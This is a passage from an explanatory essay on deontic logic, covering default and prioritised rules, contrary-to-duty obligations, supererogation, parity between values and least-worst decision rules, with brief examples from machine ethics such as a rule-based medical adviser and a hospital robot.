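The output is that you ought to return the car and ought to phone. These don't contradict each other, because r is a requirement, not a fact, and so doesn't trigger the norm against phoning. Other versions of the logic feed requirements back in as conditions, so r triggers (r, ¬t) and the output contains both t and ¬t. The choice between the two kinds of detachment therefore becomes a choice about how to run the rules. A user can also add constraints, for example that the output must be consistent with the facts.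 Since you haven't returned the car, this constraint removes r and leaves only the duty to phone.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a disadvantage of this approach is that obligations exist only as outputs, so it isn't clear how to put them inside larger sentences, such as "Ann believes that murder is wrong" or "The council may make parking fees compulsory". Ranked worlds are easier to extend to reasoning about who knows their duties.

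### How an exception defeats a rule

In the first book of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates objects to the rule that you ought to return what you have borrowed. If a friend lends you a weapon and then goes mad, you shouldn't give it back. The rule is still a good one, but it holds only by default, which means it can have exceptions like this one.

Raymond Reiter's 1980 default logic contains rules of this kind. As *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* explains, a default rule has a prerequisite, one or more justifications and a conclusion. If the prerequisite is true, you may draw the conclusion as long as each justification is consistent with what you already believe. For example, you may conclude that a dog barks unless you have learned that it is a basenji. A new premise can therefore remove a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic.

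*A logic for default deontic reasoning* applies this method to norms. Each step of a derivation carries two lists, one of things that must follow from the facts or the duties and one of things that must not. The paper's example of an exception has two rules about a dog called Fido. Let d stand for "Fido is a dog", a for "Fido is attacking a child" and k for "you kill Fido".

| Rule | Condition | Duty | What blocks it |
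|---|---|---|---|
| General | d | ¬k | A duty to do k, or the fact that d & a |
| Special | d & a | k | A duty to do ¬k |

Suppose first that you know only that Fido is a dog.

1. The condition of the general rule, d, follows from the facts.
2. d & a does not follow from them, so the special rule doesn't apply and there is no duty to kill him.
3. Nothing blocks the general rule, so you ought not to kill Fido.

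Now you learn that he is attacking a child.

1. The condition of the general rule still follows from the facts.
2. d & a now follows too, and this blocks the general rule.
3. The condition of the special rule is met, and since the general rule is blocked, there is no duty to spare him.
4. You ought to kill Fido.

The general rule is suspended during the attack, not deleted or shown to be false, and it applies again as soon as the attack is over. A derivation that uses the rule during the attack can still have the right form, but it fails the check against the facts, and the paper calls it a "paraproof" rather than a proof.

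The lists are easy to get wrong. Another example in the paper is the rule, borrowed from the philosopher John Horty, that you ought not to eat with your fingers unless the meal is asparagus. The printed formula apparently has a stray negation sign in the exception. Read literally, it forbids you to eat asparagus with your fingers and lifts the ban for every other meal.

### Exceptions and breaches

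An exception and a breach can look the same from outside. The paper discusses a set of rules about fences:

- There ought to be no fence around your house.
- If there is a fence, it ought to be white.
- If you have a dog, there ought to be a white fence.

Two neighbours each have a white fence where fences are banned, and one of them has a dog. The dog owner has done nothing wrong, because having a dog cancels the ban. The other neighbour has broken the ban and then done the next best thing by making the fence white. A formal language that produced only the verdict "your fence ought to be white" in both cases would lose this difference. The paper preserves it by listing the dog, but not the fence, among the facts that block the ban.

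For Chisholm's puzzle, the paper adds a different constraint, that duties must be consistent with the facts. In the car case, if you assume you won't return the car, you could prove that you ought to phone. You could prove that you ought to return it only without that assumption, and no proof could combine the two duties. This avoids the contradiction, but again, once you assume you will break a duty, you can no longer prove that you have it.

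Sometimes a duty has to remain in force after someone breaks it. The paper also has a rule that if you double-park, and you ought not to double-park, then you ought to pay a fine. If the ban disappeared whenever someone broke it, nobody would ever owe the fine. In this case, the paper therefore leaves out the constraint that requires consistency with the facts. That gives the right answer, but only because the writer of the rules already knew the answer and chose the constraints to match. Gentle murder also remains a problem, because the paper derives that someone ought to kill gently from the assumption that she kills, without requiring the killing to be settled first.

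### Rules with priorities

Default rules can conflict without either being an exception to the other. In a standard example, Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally aren't, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Whichever rule you apply first blocks the other, so you can conclude either that Nixon was a pacifist or that he wasn't.

Horty's remedy is to rank the rules. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), which uses his framework to design artificial agents, describes a theory of this kind as a set of facts, a set of default rules and a priority order on those rules. To find your obligations, you look for a set of rules to accept. A rule is triggered if its premise follows from the facts together with the conclusions of the rules you have accepted. It is conflicted if those facts and conclusions contradict its conclusion. Roughly, a rule is binding if it is triggered,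 isn't conflicted and isn't overridden by a stronger triggered rule, and the set you accept should contain exactly the binding rules.

The order of priority can depend on circumstances. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) explains that in Horty's more elaborate theories, reasons determine which rules take priority. For instance, a further default rule might rank a police officer's signals above the traffic lights, and evidence that the officer is an impostor could defeat that rule.

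Dennis and Perea del Olmo, in *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning*, wrote a program that combines Horty's "ought" with an existing logic of defeasible rules. They tried it on some rules from the Covid-19 pandemic:

- Everyone ought to get vaccinated. A stronger rule exempts people with a medical reason not to.
- Everyone ought to wear a face mask. A stronger rule exempts people who hold an exemption.
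- Unvaccinated people ought not to go to work. A stronger rule lifts this for key workers.
- Unvaccinated people ought not to go to the pub.

Ms C. is an unvaccinated key worker with a medical reason not to have the vaccine. According to the program, she ought to wear a mask and ought not to go to the pub. Ms L. is also unvaccinated and has the same duties, but because no exception applies to her, she also ought to get vaccinated and stay away from work.

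Staying away from the pub is a contrary-to-duty obligation for Ms L., because she ought to have been vaccinated, but an ordinary conditional duty for Ms C., because she has broken no rule. The program handles both by factual detachment. The duty Ms L. has broken remains in force alongside the duties that follow from the breach. No contradiction arises, because no rule requires vaccinated people to do the opposite of what it requires of the unvaccinated.

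Dennis and Perea del Olmo see the main advantage of priorities as keeping exceptions separate from rules. To add an exemption, someone writes a new line and ranks it above the old rule, leaving the old rule unchanged. In the logic with the rules about Fido, someone would have to add the exception to the general rule's list. Priorities are easier to maintain when guidance changes every few weeks, but a reader who looks only at the general rule won't learn that it has exceptions.

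The program can't derive a duty to take the means from a duty to achieve the end. Given that a government ought to enable international travel, and that vaccine passports would enable it, the program doesn't conclude that the government ought to introduce them. Dennis and Perea del Olmo suggest that the logic should at least allow the step from "X brings about Y" and "you ought to do Y" to "you ought to do X". The logic with the rules about Fido can include such a step, which leads from a duty not to pollute to a duty to cycle. But walking and staying in bed also avoid polluting, and if every sufficient means is obligatory, people have many duties that they can't fulfil together. A usable rule would have to compare the means, which requires more information than which actions bring about which outcomes.

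In Dennis and Perea del Olmo's second test, an 88-year-old woman, Mrs A., has severe anaemia, probably from stomach bleeding that could kill her, and refuses to be examined. The program advised the doctor to obtain her consent, examine her, treat her and consult her next of kin. It couldn't express that consent has to come before the examination, or that the duty to examine her depends on her answer. Its advice was the same whether or not she had refused. It stopped recommending treatment only when the researchers added that she had refused in a living will.

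A default rule that anaemic patients are not in their right mind was enough to set her refusal aside. Low haemoglobin can affect a person's judgement, but under this rule it is presumed to have done so until there is evidence to the contrary. If patients were instead presumed competent unless something besides the anaemia suggested otherwise, her refusal would have stood.

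## Good, bad, better and beyond duty

You can fulfil a duty not to pollute by cycling, walking or staying at home. To choose among these, you need to know which are better than others, and the operators O and P can't express that. Logicians who add evaluative terms usually take "better than" as basic and try to define "good" and "bad" from it.

### How "better" behaves

It is convenient to start from "at least as good as", written ≥. A is better than B, or A > B, if A ≥ B but not B ≥ A. They are equally good if A ≥ B and B ≥ A. The usual theory makes three assumptions:

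- Reflexivity: A ≥ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≥ B and B ≥ C, then A ≥ C.
- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≥ B or B ≥ A.

Only reflexivity is uncontroversial. Xavier Parent's chapter in the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems Volume 2* (Gabbay, Horty and colleagues, 2021) notes that moral philosophers and economists have questioned transitivity. One argument uses a long series of pains, each of which seems worse than the one before because it is only slightly milder but lasts much longer. By transitivity, a mild ache lasting centuries is worse than a year of agony, which many people deny. Completeness fails if some options can't be ranked against each other.

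Hansson observes that a formal model of preference also needs a definite set of alternatives, which informal discussions often take for granted. In the simplest case, the alternatives exclude one another, like the main courses on a menu when you may order only one. Hansson calls preferences among such alternatives exclusionary. But people also compare things that can happen together. You might think it better to buy your friend dinner than to charge her battery, though you could do both. Hansson calls these preferences combinative, and he looks for ways to derive them from exclusionary ones, so that preferences over whole outcomes determine preferences over their parts.

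Sören Halldén and von Wright earlier proposed comparing each thing without the other, so that p is better than q if (p & ¬q) > (q & ¬p). For example, dinner is better than a full battery if dinner without a full battery is better than a full battery without dinner. This definition seems sensible, but it has an odd consequence when p stands for "you receive 100" and q for "you receive 50".

1. p is better than q. (premise)
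2. (p & ¬q) > (q & ¬p) (from 1, by the definition)
3. (¬q & ¬¬p) > (¬p & ¬¬q) (from 2, replacing each side by an equivalent)
4. ¬q is better than ¬p. (from 3, by the definition)

So it is better not to receive 50 than not to receive 100. Most people would hesitate to agree, because you might receive nothing in either case. The definition excludes that possibility because it covers only outcomes in which you receive exactly one of the two sums.

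A comparison between parts of outcomes also leaves open what else might differ between the outcomes. We can't always require everything else to be equal. If charging the battery takes an hour, for example, a full battery may mean a late return. Anyone who compares parts of outcomes therefore has to specify which whole outcomes they are comparing.

### Two definitions of "good"

The American philosopher Albert Brogan proposed in 1919 that something is good if it is better than its negation, and bad if it is worse. Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa later preferred to call something good if it is better than a neutral state, such as the fact that you are wearing black socks, and bad if it is worse than one.

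Suppose the brakes of the borrowed car fail, and you can steer either into a hedge, which will dent the door, or into a wall, which will wreck the car. A dented door is then better than its negation, because if the door isn't dented the car is wrecked. It is therefore good by Brogan's definition. But it is worse than black socks, so it is bad by the other definition. A passenger might well say "It's good that we hit the hedge", meaning that the alternative was worse, without thinking that the dent was good in itself.

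The definitions also give different results for favours. Buying your friend dinner is better than not buying it, so by Brogan's definition not buying it is bad, and so is omitting any other favour. If "bad" instead means worse than something neutral, not buying dinner may be neither good nor bad, which is closer to what most people think. This second definition also lets us describe someone who has only bad options, which Brogan's rules out because p and ¬p can't each be worse than the other.

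The drawback is that we have to find a neutral point. If we use a tautology, the two definitions become equivalent on one common measure of value, which takes the value of a state to be the probability-weighted average value of the outcomes in which it holds. The tautology p ∨ ¬p holds in all the outcomes, so its value lies between the value of p and the value of ¬p. If p is better than ¬p, it is also better than the tautology, and the dented door again counts as good. To avoid this result, we need a neutral point that doesn't depend on which outcomes are available.

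### Doing more than you must

Goodness isn't enough to explain why dinner is more than duty asks. Returning the car on time is also good, but it is required. The philosopher Paul McNamara therefore combines the two families of terms. His logic, which he presented in *Doing well enough* (1996), keeps the division of worlds into acceptable and unacceptable and adds a ranking of the acceptable ones. It has three new operators besides O:

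| Symbol | Read as | True when |
|---|---|---|
| MIp | The minimum involves p | p is true in all the lowest-ranked acceptable worlds |
| MAp | The maximum involves p | p is true in all the highest-ranked acceptable worlds |
| INp | p is morally indifferent | At every level of the acceptable worlds, p is true in some and false in others |

McNamara's exact conditions for MI and MA also cover rankings that have no lowest or highest level. He defines something as beyond the call of duty if it is permitted but the minimum excludes it (Pp & MI¬p), and as permissibly suboptimal if it is permitted but the maximum excludes it (Pp & MA¬p).

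The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Framework for Common Sense Morality in Non-Conflict Contexts* illustrates these concepts with someone who has to contact you on business and can email, phone or visit. If a more personal approach is better, emailing is the least he can do and visiting is the best he can do. Phoning is both beyond the call and permissibly suboptimal. Whether he wears black socks that day is indifferent. All three options are optional, but none is indifferent, because the choice among them affects how well he does.

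McNamara reads O as "must" and MA as "ought". In Gabbay and colleagues' handbook, he gives several reasons for separating the two words. A deadline is a time by which you must finish, not merely one by which you ought to. An employer who says you must do something is giving an order, while one who says you ought to is usually giving advice. "You ought to take this exit" suggests that another exit would do. If no other exit would, you could complain that the speaker should have said "must".

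Treating "ought" and "must" as synonyms leaves little room for acts beyond duty. It seems obvious that you ought to do the best you can. If "ought" means "must", you are required to do so, and nobody can do more than that. McNamara's logic avoids this conclusion by writing "ought" as MA and "must" as O. "You ought to buy your friend dinner, but you don't have to" becomes MAb & ¬Ob, which is consistent. With one symbol for both words, it would be a contradiction.

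### The charge and the dinner

We can now write down the rest of the borrowed-car case. As before, r stands for "you return the car by noon", c for "the car has the same charge as before" and b for "you buy dinner". Let f stand for "the battery is full", and suppose that it wasn't full when you took the car. The acceptable worlds might rank like this:

| Rank | Back by noon? | Battery | Dinner? |
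|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Yes | Full | Yes |
| Second | Yes | As before | Yes |
| Third | Yes | Full | No |
| Lowest acceptable | Yes | As before | No |

Worlds in which you are late, or bring the car back with less charge than it had, are unacceptable. "The least you can do is bring it back on time with the charge it had" is MI(r & c). "Buying dinner is more than duty asks" is Pb & MI¬b, where MI¬b means that someone who does only the minimum doesn't buy dinner.

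Having the same charge as before is part of the minimum, but it isn't obligatory, because you may also bring the car back with more. What you must do is bring it back with no less. We can also derive that you needn't fill the battery:

1. MI(r & c) (premise)
2. MIc (from 1)
3. O(c → ¬f) (premise, since the battery wasn't full before)
4. MI(c → ¬f) (from 3, because the minimum includes whatever is obligatory)
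5. MI¬f (from 2 and 4, by a version of axiom K for MI)
6. P¬f (from 5, because whatever the minimum includes is permitted)

This is only half of the conclusion that a full charge is optional. The other half, that you may fill the battery, doesn't follow from the formulas, so we have to add Pf as a premise.

Standard deontic logic can't express the claim that buying dinner is beyond the call of duty. If we reverse the ranking of the acceptable worlds, buying dinner becomes part of the minimum, so the claim changes from true to false. But the same worlds are still acceptable, and the same sentences are true in each, so every formula of standard deontic logic keeps its truth value.

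The ranking doesn't explain where the line between acceptable and unacceptable worlds comes from. McNamara suggests there may be two rankings, for example one by justice and one by social welfare. Only the most just worlds would be acceptable, and social welfare would rank worlds that are equally just. This would explain why an expensive dinner can't make up for a stolen car. His printed definition of the combined ranking apparently contains a slip, because it counts a world as at least as good as another whenever it is at least as just. Equally just worlds therefore always tie, and social welfare never matters.

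Whether something is indifferent can also depend on whether we consider only the acceptable worlds. Suppose you could write down your friend's phone number before you set off. If you are back by noon, having the number makes no difference to how well you have behaved. If you are late, it may determine whether you can phone. McNamara's informal explanation of indifference includes the unacceptable levels, so having the number isn't indifferent. His formal system counts only the acceptable levels, so having the number is indifferent there.

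### Is it really beyond duty?

A review of *Doing well enough* objects that the paper's definition of the supererogatory doesn't seem to match the intuitive concept. Suppose you have a jacket that you would wear only if you took your friend to dinner. Wearing it is permitted, and you don't wear it in any of the lowest acceptable worlds, so the definition counts wearing it as beyond the call of duty, though nobody would thank you for it. The definition includes whatever accompanies doing more than the minimum, even things that don't contribute to it.

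Many philosophers would also say that a supererogatory act has to deserve praise. Someone who buys dinner only to show off has done more than he had to, but may not deserve praise for it. McNamara treats praise separately, by ranking facts by how well they reflect on a person. A fact is praiseworthy if it ranks above a tautology and blameworthy if it ranks below one. A tautology is a reasonable neutral point because nobody deserves credit or blame for a truth of logic. On the classical definition, an act is supererogatory if it is optional, doing it is praiseworthy and omitting it isn't blameworthy. McNamara thinks this definition fails too, but his language can at least express it. The added distinctions make the classification more complex. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the division into obligatory, optional and forbidden grows to twelve categories in his first logic,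 and to eighty-four with praise and blame.

Some philosophers deny that anything is beyond duty. *must we be perfect* (2021), which makes a case against supererogation, rejects the common definition "good but not obligatory". If duty requires the best possible act, a lesser act may be fairly good and not obligatory without going beyond duty. McNamara's definition avoids this problem because it requires the act to be permitted. People who think only the best is acceptable can also state their view in his language. All the acceptable worlds then rank equally, so the minimum is the same as the maximum and nothing is beyond duty. His logic therefore does well on the test of neutrality.

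### Options that resist ranking

You could thank your friend by buying her dinner or mending her bicycle, but you don't have time for both. Perhaps neither option is better, and they aren't equally good either. Edwin Mares and McNamara devised a weaker logic that allows acceptable worlds to be unranked in this way. If the two best worlds are unranked relative to each other, and you buy dinner in one but not in the other, MAb and MA¬b are both true. If MA is read as "ought", you ought to buy dinner and you also ought not to. The weaker logic avoids a contradiction because it doesn't let us combine these into MA(b & ¬b).

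It would be simpler to say that the dinner and the bicycle are equally good. The small-improvement argument is meant to show that this is often wrong:

1. Dinner isn't better than the bicycle, and the bicycle isn't better than dinner. (premise)
2. Dinner with dessert is better than dinner without it. (premise)
3. If dinner and the bicycle were equally good, dinner with dessert would be better than the bicycle. (from 2, by transitivity)
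4. Dinner with dessert isn't better than the bicycle. (premise)
5. Dinner and the bicycle aren't equally good. (from 3 and 4)

Many philosophers conclude that such options are incomparable. Ruth Chang thinks they are comparable but stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity. As Chang explains in *Human in the Loop!*, options on a par usually differ in kind, each is better in some respects, and overall they are in the same neighbourhood of value. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, she accepts that one length must be greater than, less than or equal to another, but denies that this is true of values.

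The small-improvement argument doesn't establish whether the options are on a par or incomparable. Chang offers two reasons for choosing parity. The first is that incomparable options are outside the scope of rational choice, yet people often seem to choose rationally between careers or cities. The second is that, according to Chang, one tiny improvement can't make comparable things incomparable. A stale sandwich is a worse present than a mended bicycle, so the two are comparable. Many tiny improvements can turn the sandwich into a good dinner, so she concludes that the dinner and the bicycle are comparable too. Her critics point out that this resembles the argument that removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something that isn't a heap. The same kind of reasoning would also prove that the good dinner is still worse than the bicycle.

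### Permissible preferences

The philosopher Włodek Rabinowicz gives parity a more exact meaning by asking which preferences are permissible. Suppose there are two permissible ways to rank the presents:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| One permissible ranking | Dinner with dessert | Dinner | Bicycle |
| Another permissible ranking | Bicycle | Dinner with dessert | Dinner |

In his model, A is better than B if every permissible ranking puts A above B, and they are equally good if every permissible ranking ties them. They are on a par if one permissible ranking puts A above B and another puts B above A. They are incomparable if every permissible ranking leaves them unranked.

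Dinner with dessert is above plain dinner in both rankings, so it is better. Each kind of dinner is above the bicycle in one ranking and below it in the other, so both are on a par with it. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. "Better" also remains transitive, because if all permissible rankings put A above B and B above C, they all put A above C.

The model allows many other value relations. A person can have four attitudes towards two options, A and B: preferring A, preferring B, being indifferent, or having no settled attitude. Any combination of these might be permissible, as long as at least one is, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 cases. For example, it might be permissible to prefer A or to be indifferent, but not to prefer B.

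Rabinowicz reverses the usual order of definition by defining "A is better than B" as "we are required to prefer A to B". Parity resembles free choice permission, with preferences in place of actions. The model therefore faces the same worry as other attempts to define one family of terms by the other. If someone asks why it is impermissible to prefer plain dinner to dinner with dessert, the natural answer is that dinner with dessert is better, and then the definition explains nothing.

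### Vagueness and ignorance

Other philosophers think the appearance of parity has a more ordinary cause. John Broome, for instance, has argued that "better than" is vague. On one version of this view, the two rankings in the table are two ways of making the phrase precise. Each ranks one of dinner and the bicycle above the other, so it is true that one is better, but indeterminate which. If the problem is instead ignorance, one of the rankings is correct and we don't know which.

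The same table therefore fits three theories, but the sentence "One of them is better, or they are equally good" is false if the options are on a par and true if the problem is vagueness or ignorance.

Chang has argued against the ignorance explanation with the example of someone tasting coffee and tea. She may find that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea wouldn't taste better than the coffee either. There seems to be no hidden fact for her to discover. This is a fairly good reply for tastes but much less convincing for careers, where people don't know how their lives would turn out.

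*Human in the Loop!* argues that if you are uncertain which option is better, or if the options are incomparable, or if a relevant concept is vague, the way the options relate always permits you to choose arbitrarily, such as by tossing a coin, but that it never does in a hard choice between options on a par. But people's objection to a coin toss may not show that the options are on a par. Most people would object to tossing a coin over where a child should live even if they were sure that one home was better and just didn't know which. They may object because so much is at stake, or because they think someone should first try to find out more.

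Chang wants designers of AI systems to account for parity. A system that chooses by giving each option a single number can't represent parity, because two numbers are either equal or one is greater. Chang notes that some advanced designs allow for uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, but says that none allows for hard choices as she understands them. She proposes that the machine recognize when options are on a par and then involve a human. Her project at Oxford's Faculty of Law, described in *The Parity Model*, has an AI safety grant from the British research funder UKRI.

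A program could do part of this with Rabinowicz's model by storing several permissible rankings, reporting that one option is better only when all of them agree, and referring the other cases to a person. This would be just as useful if Broome were right, since the program still wouldn't report that one option was better when the rankings disagreed. But it couldn't indicate whether the person should look for more information, settle on a more precise meaning of "better" or choose freely, because the stored rankings would be the same in all three situations.

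## The least-worst outcome

People look for the least-worst outcome when every option is bad. It differs from "the least you can do", which is the lowest of the acceptable options. Choosing it seems to require only the relation "better than", but people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about which bad option is best.

### Three farmers and a flood

A river is rising above land that belongs to three farmers, Ann, Ben and Cal. An engineer controls the floodgates and has three options. If she leaves the gates shut (A), the flood will ruin most of Cal's crop. If she opens them all a little (B), each farmer will lose some of the crop. If she opens only the gate above Ann's land (C), only Ann will lose anything. The engineer once promised Ann that she would never flood her fields, and she ranks keeping promises above preventing financial losses. The losses, in weeks of income, are:

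| Option | Ann | Ben | Cal | Total | Largest loss | Promise to Ann |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | Kept |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | Broken |
| C | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Broken |

Let h₁(x), h₂(x) and h₃(x) stand for the harm that option x does to each farmer. Let v₁(x) measure how badly x breaks the highest-ranked rule, v₂(x) how badly it breaks the next, and so on. "Least-worst" can then mean at least three things:

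| Meaning | Choose the option x with | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest total harm | the lowest h₁(x) + h₂(x) + h₃(x) | C |
| Smallest harm to the person who suffers most | the lowest max(h₁(x), h₂(x), h₃(x)) | B |
| Breach of the lowest-ranked rules only | the lowest v₁(x), with ties broken by v₂(x), then v₃(x) and so on | A |

All three methods can give harsh results. Minimizing the total ignores how the harm is distributed, so it would let Ann lose five weeks' income to spare the three farmers two weeks each. Minimizing the largest loss ignores how many people suffer, so it would make a thousand farmers lose three weeks' income each to stop one from losing four. Ranking the rules would favour A even if Cal were going to lose his whole farm.

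"The worst-off person" is also ambiguous, because the person who loses most may not be the one who ends up with least. If Ann is nearly bankrupt, losing three weeks' income might leave her worse off than Cal would be after losing seven. To protect whoever ends up with least, the engineer should then choose A instead of B.

### When nobody knows what will happen

The engineer knew what each option would do. A farmer who is choosing a crop doesn't know what the weather will be. Suppose these are her possible losses, again in weeks of income:

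| Crop | Dry | Wet | Windy | Hail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barley | 0 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Potatoes | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Beans | 5 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

If the four kinds of weather are equally likely, beans have the lowest average loss. But the farmer may have no idea how likely they are. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) mentions a rule that a moral theory could use in such cases. The rule, called maximin, is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If h(x, s) is the harm that option x does in circumstances s, this means choosing the x whose maximum h(x, s) over all s is lowest. By this rule, the farmer should plant barley, because it can't cost her more than eight weeks' income.

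Maximin bases the choice on the harm done in hail, even if it hails once in a century and ruins every crop anyway. Another rule avoids this by using regret, the difference between the harm you suffer and the least you could have suffered in the same circumstances. You choose the option x with the smallest maximum regret across all circumstances s, where the regret is h(x, s) − min h(y, s) and the minimum is over all the available options y. In hail, the least possible loss is eight weeks, so the regrets are only 0 for barley, 2 for potatoes and 1 for beans. The largest regrets in any weather are 7, 3 and 5 respectively, so she should plant potatoes.

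The regret rule also has a defect, because adding an option that isn't chosen can change the choice among the others. Suppose the farmer could also grow mushrooms in a shed, which would cost her nine weeks' income in ordinary weather but nothing in hail. The least possible loss in hail is now 0. The largest regrets become 8 for barley, 10 for potatoes, 9 for beans and 9 for mushrooms, so a farmer following the rule switches from potatoes to barley.

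### Breaking only the lowest-ranked rules

A ranking of rules also needs to allow for uncertainty. Lee-Stronach imagines an official deciding whether to raise the speed limit for autonomous vehicles. The official believes that no amount of passenger satisfaction could justify a pedestrian's death, but either decision might lead to more deaths. Some philosophers represent a belief like this by giving a death infinite negative value. Each decision's probability-weighted average value is then minus infinity, so the two count as equally good even if one is far more dangerous.

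Lee-Stronach's remedy is to give each option a list of finite values, one for safety and one for satisfaction. The official compares the average values for safety and considers satisfaction only if they tie. This works for the speed limit, but the tiniest difference in the risk of death then outweighs any amount of convenience. The official could ignore risks below some threshold, but then each of a thousand journeys might be permissible by itself while the thousand together were not. Lee-Stronach discusses both difficulties and argues that theories with strict priorities can survive them.

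Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, apply ranked principles to an imaginary hospital robot with three patients and a limited battery. Suppose the robot could resuscitate one patient now, or recharge and probably resuscitate several others later. A robot that maximized expected value might leave the first patient to die. Baum and colleagues think the robot should stay, partly because people who saw it leave would no longer trust it. In their scheme, the robot first uses the principles to rule out forbidden options, then chooses among the rest to pursue its ordinary goals.

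Only the highest-ranked applicable principles affect which options are permitted. This differs from the formula with v₁ and v₂, where lower-ranked rules break ties. If the engineer could keep her promise to Ann in two ways, one much worse for Cal than the other, the scheme would permit both, even if a lower-ranked rule prohibited harming farmers.

Designers of self-driving cars use a similar device called a rulebook, which is a set of rules with an order of priority and a measure of how badly a planned path would break each one. If a parked lorry blocks the lane, for example, every path may break some rule. A least-violating plan might cross a solid line, because the rule against this ranks below the rule against collisions. A rulebook may also leave some rules unranked relative to each other. If two paths each break a rule that the other keeps, it's possible that neither is better.

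### The best option and options that nothing beats

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished two senses in which an option can be at the top of a ranking. An option is best, or "optimal", if it is at least as good as every other option. It is unbeaten, or "maximal", if no other option is better than it. The two are the same when any two options can be ranked, but when some can't be, an option can be unbeaten without being best.

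Suppose the engineer thinks one option is better than another only if it has both a smaller total loss and a smaller largest loss. C beats A, because C's total and largest losses are both 5 and A's are both 7. Neither B nor C beats the other, because C has the smaller total loss and B has the smaller largest loss. B and C are therefore both unbeaten, and neither is best. If she also requires the better option to be no worse at keeping promises, C no longer beats A, and all three options are unbeaten.

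A finite set of options always contains one that no other option beats, provided that "better than" has no cycles. We can find one by starting with any option and repeatedly moving to an option that beats the current one. Because there are no cycles, we never return to an option we have left, and because there are finitely many options, we eventually reach one that nothing beats.

Both conditions matter. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, every option is beaten. If an official must impose a fine above zero, and a smaller fine is always better, then there is a better choice than any amount she picks. These conditions don't guarantee a best option unless the ranking is also complete.

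When a ranking is incomplete, there may be no single least-worst option, but there will be at least one that no other option beats. A person or program that settles for an unbeaten option has to remember the options it has already given up. Otherwise, someone with a voucher for dinner with dessert might swap it for a bicycle, which is no worse, and then swap the bicycle for dinner without dessert, which is no worse than the bicycle but is worse than the voucher she started with.

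### Can every option be wrong?

An option may seem wrong even when no alternative is better. Lou Goble's chapter in the first volume of the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Gabbay, Horty and colleagues, 2013) begins with Ada, who has promised to take her son to the circus on Friday afternoon. She also ought to attend an important meeting of her committee at the same time. Many people would say that whatever she chooses, she will fail to do something she ought to do. Let c stand for "Ada goes to the circus" and m for "Ada attends the meeting".

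1. Oc (premise)
2. Om (premise)
3. O(c & m) (from 1 and 2, because if you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both)
4. ◇(c & m) (from 3, because "ought" implies "can")

But Ada can't do both, so someone who accepts lines 1 and 2 has to reject one of the two principles. Without aggregation, the principle used in line 3, Ada has two duties but no duty to do the impossible. But then "you ought to buy bread" and "you ought to buy milk" no longer imply that you ought to buy both. The no-conflict axiom or the inheritance rule must also be rejected. Going to the circus rules out attending the meeting, so by inheritance Ada ought not to attend it, though she also ought to attend it.

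If we instead reject the principle that "ought" implies "can", Ada has a duty to do both things even though she can't. That may be tolerable, but directly contradictory duties, such as those from promising both to meet Jones and not to meet him, would still make everything obligatory, so we also have to restrict inheritance.

Keeping only part of inheritance, the step from O(p & q) to Oq, brings back all of it if the logic lets logically equivalent formulas replace each other. If p → q is provable, p is equivalent to (p & q), so we can go from Op to O(p & q) and then to Oq. This is a reason to limit replacement, another of the strategies that Goble examines. He also considers more radical ones, such as paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything.

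Another approach is to deny that there is a conflict, for example by using different operators for Ada's duties as a parent and as a member of the committee. The formulas are then consistent, but they don't determine where she should go on Friday. Goble finds little consensus on how logicians should deal with these conflicts.

Ranked rules can also produce dilemmas. In Baum and colleagues' scheme, when several principles share the highest rank, an option is permitted only if it satisfies all of them, and sometimes no option does. They leave open what the robot should do then. If it must never stop operating and must do only what is permitted, its designers have to choose principles that can't conflict in this way. This choice makes the robot easier to run, but it doesn't show that real dilemmas are impossible.

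### Permitted or only excused

Suppose someone forces you to play Russian roulette on another person, but lets you choose whether to load five or six bullets into the six-chamber revolver. Lee-Stronach uses this case to ask what it means to permit the least wrongful act. You ought to use five bullets, because this gives the victim some chance of survival. But it sounds bizarre to say that you are permitted to fire a revolver with five bullets at someone who hasn't consented.

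Some theories hold that whether an act is forbidden depends only on the act, and never on the alternatives. Lee-Stronach proves that these theories can't satisfy three modest conditions together:

- Some acts are forbidden because they are risky, even though they aren't certain to violate a moral norm.
- Every act is either permitted or forbidden.
- If one act is at least as good as another in all possible circumstances and better in some, you should choose it over the other.

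The proof takes an act that is forbidden because of its risk and puts it in a situation where it is better than all the alternatives in the third condition's sense. For example, a doctor may have to choose between a drug that will probably kill the patient and one that certainly will. Under the third condition, she should give the first drug. But if giving it is forbidden in other situations, a theory of this kind has to forbid it here too.

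Lee-Stronach's solution is to forbid any act that is more wrongful than it has to be. Using five bullets is then permissible, but only in what he calls a very thin sense. The act is still wrongful and may be a reason for shame, compensation or even punishment. His account still allows for dilemmas. If "permissible" means "not defeated by any other option", there is a dilemma whenever each option is defeated by another.

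A language needs one term for what you should choose from the available options and another for what remains wrong about that choice. A single word for "permitted" can't express both. If an engineer floods Ann's land because doing so minimizes total harm, the engineer may have made the right choice and still owe Ann compensation.

An excuse, by contrast, concerns blame. If the engineer promised Ann something that no sensible engineer would have promised, the engineer is partly to blame for having only bad options. If the flood was unforeseeable, the engineer may have an excuse for breaking the promise. The engineer could choose the same gates in both cases, so we can't tell just from an option being least-worst whether choosing it is wrong or whether anyone is to blame.

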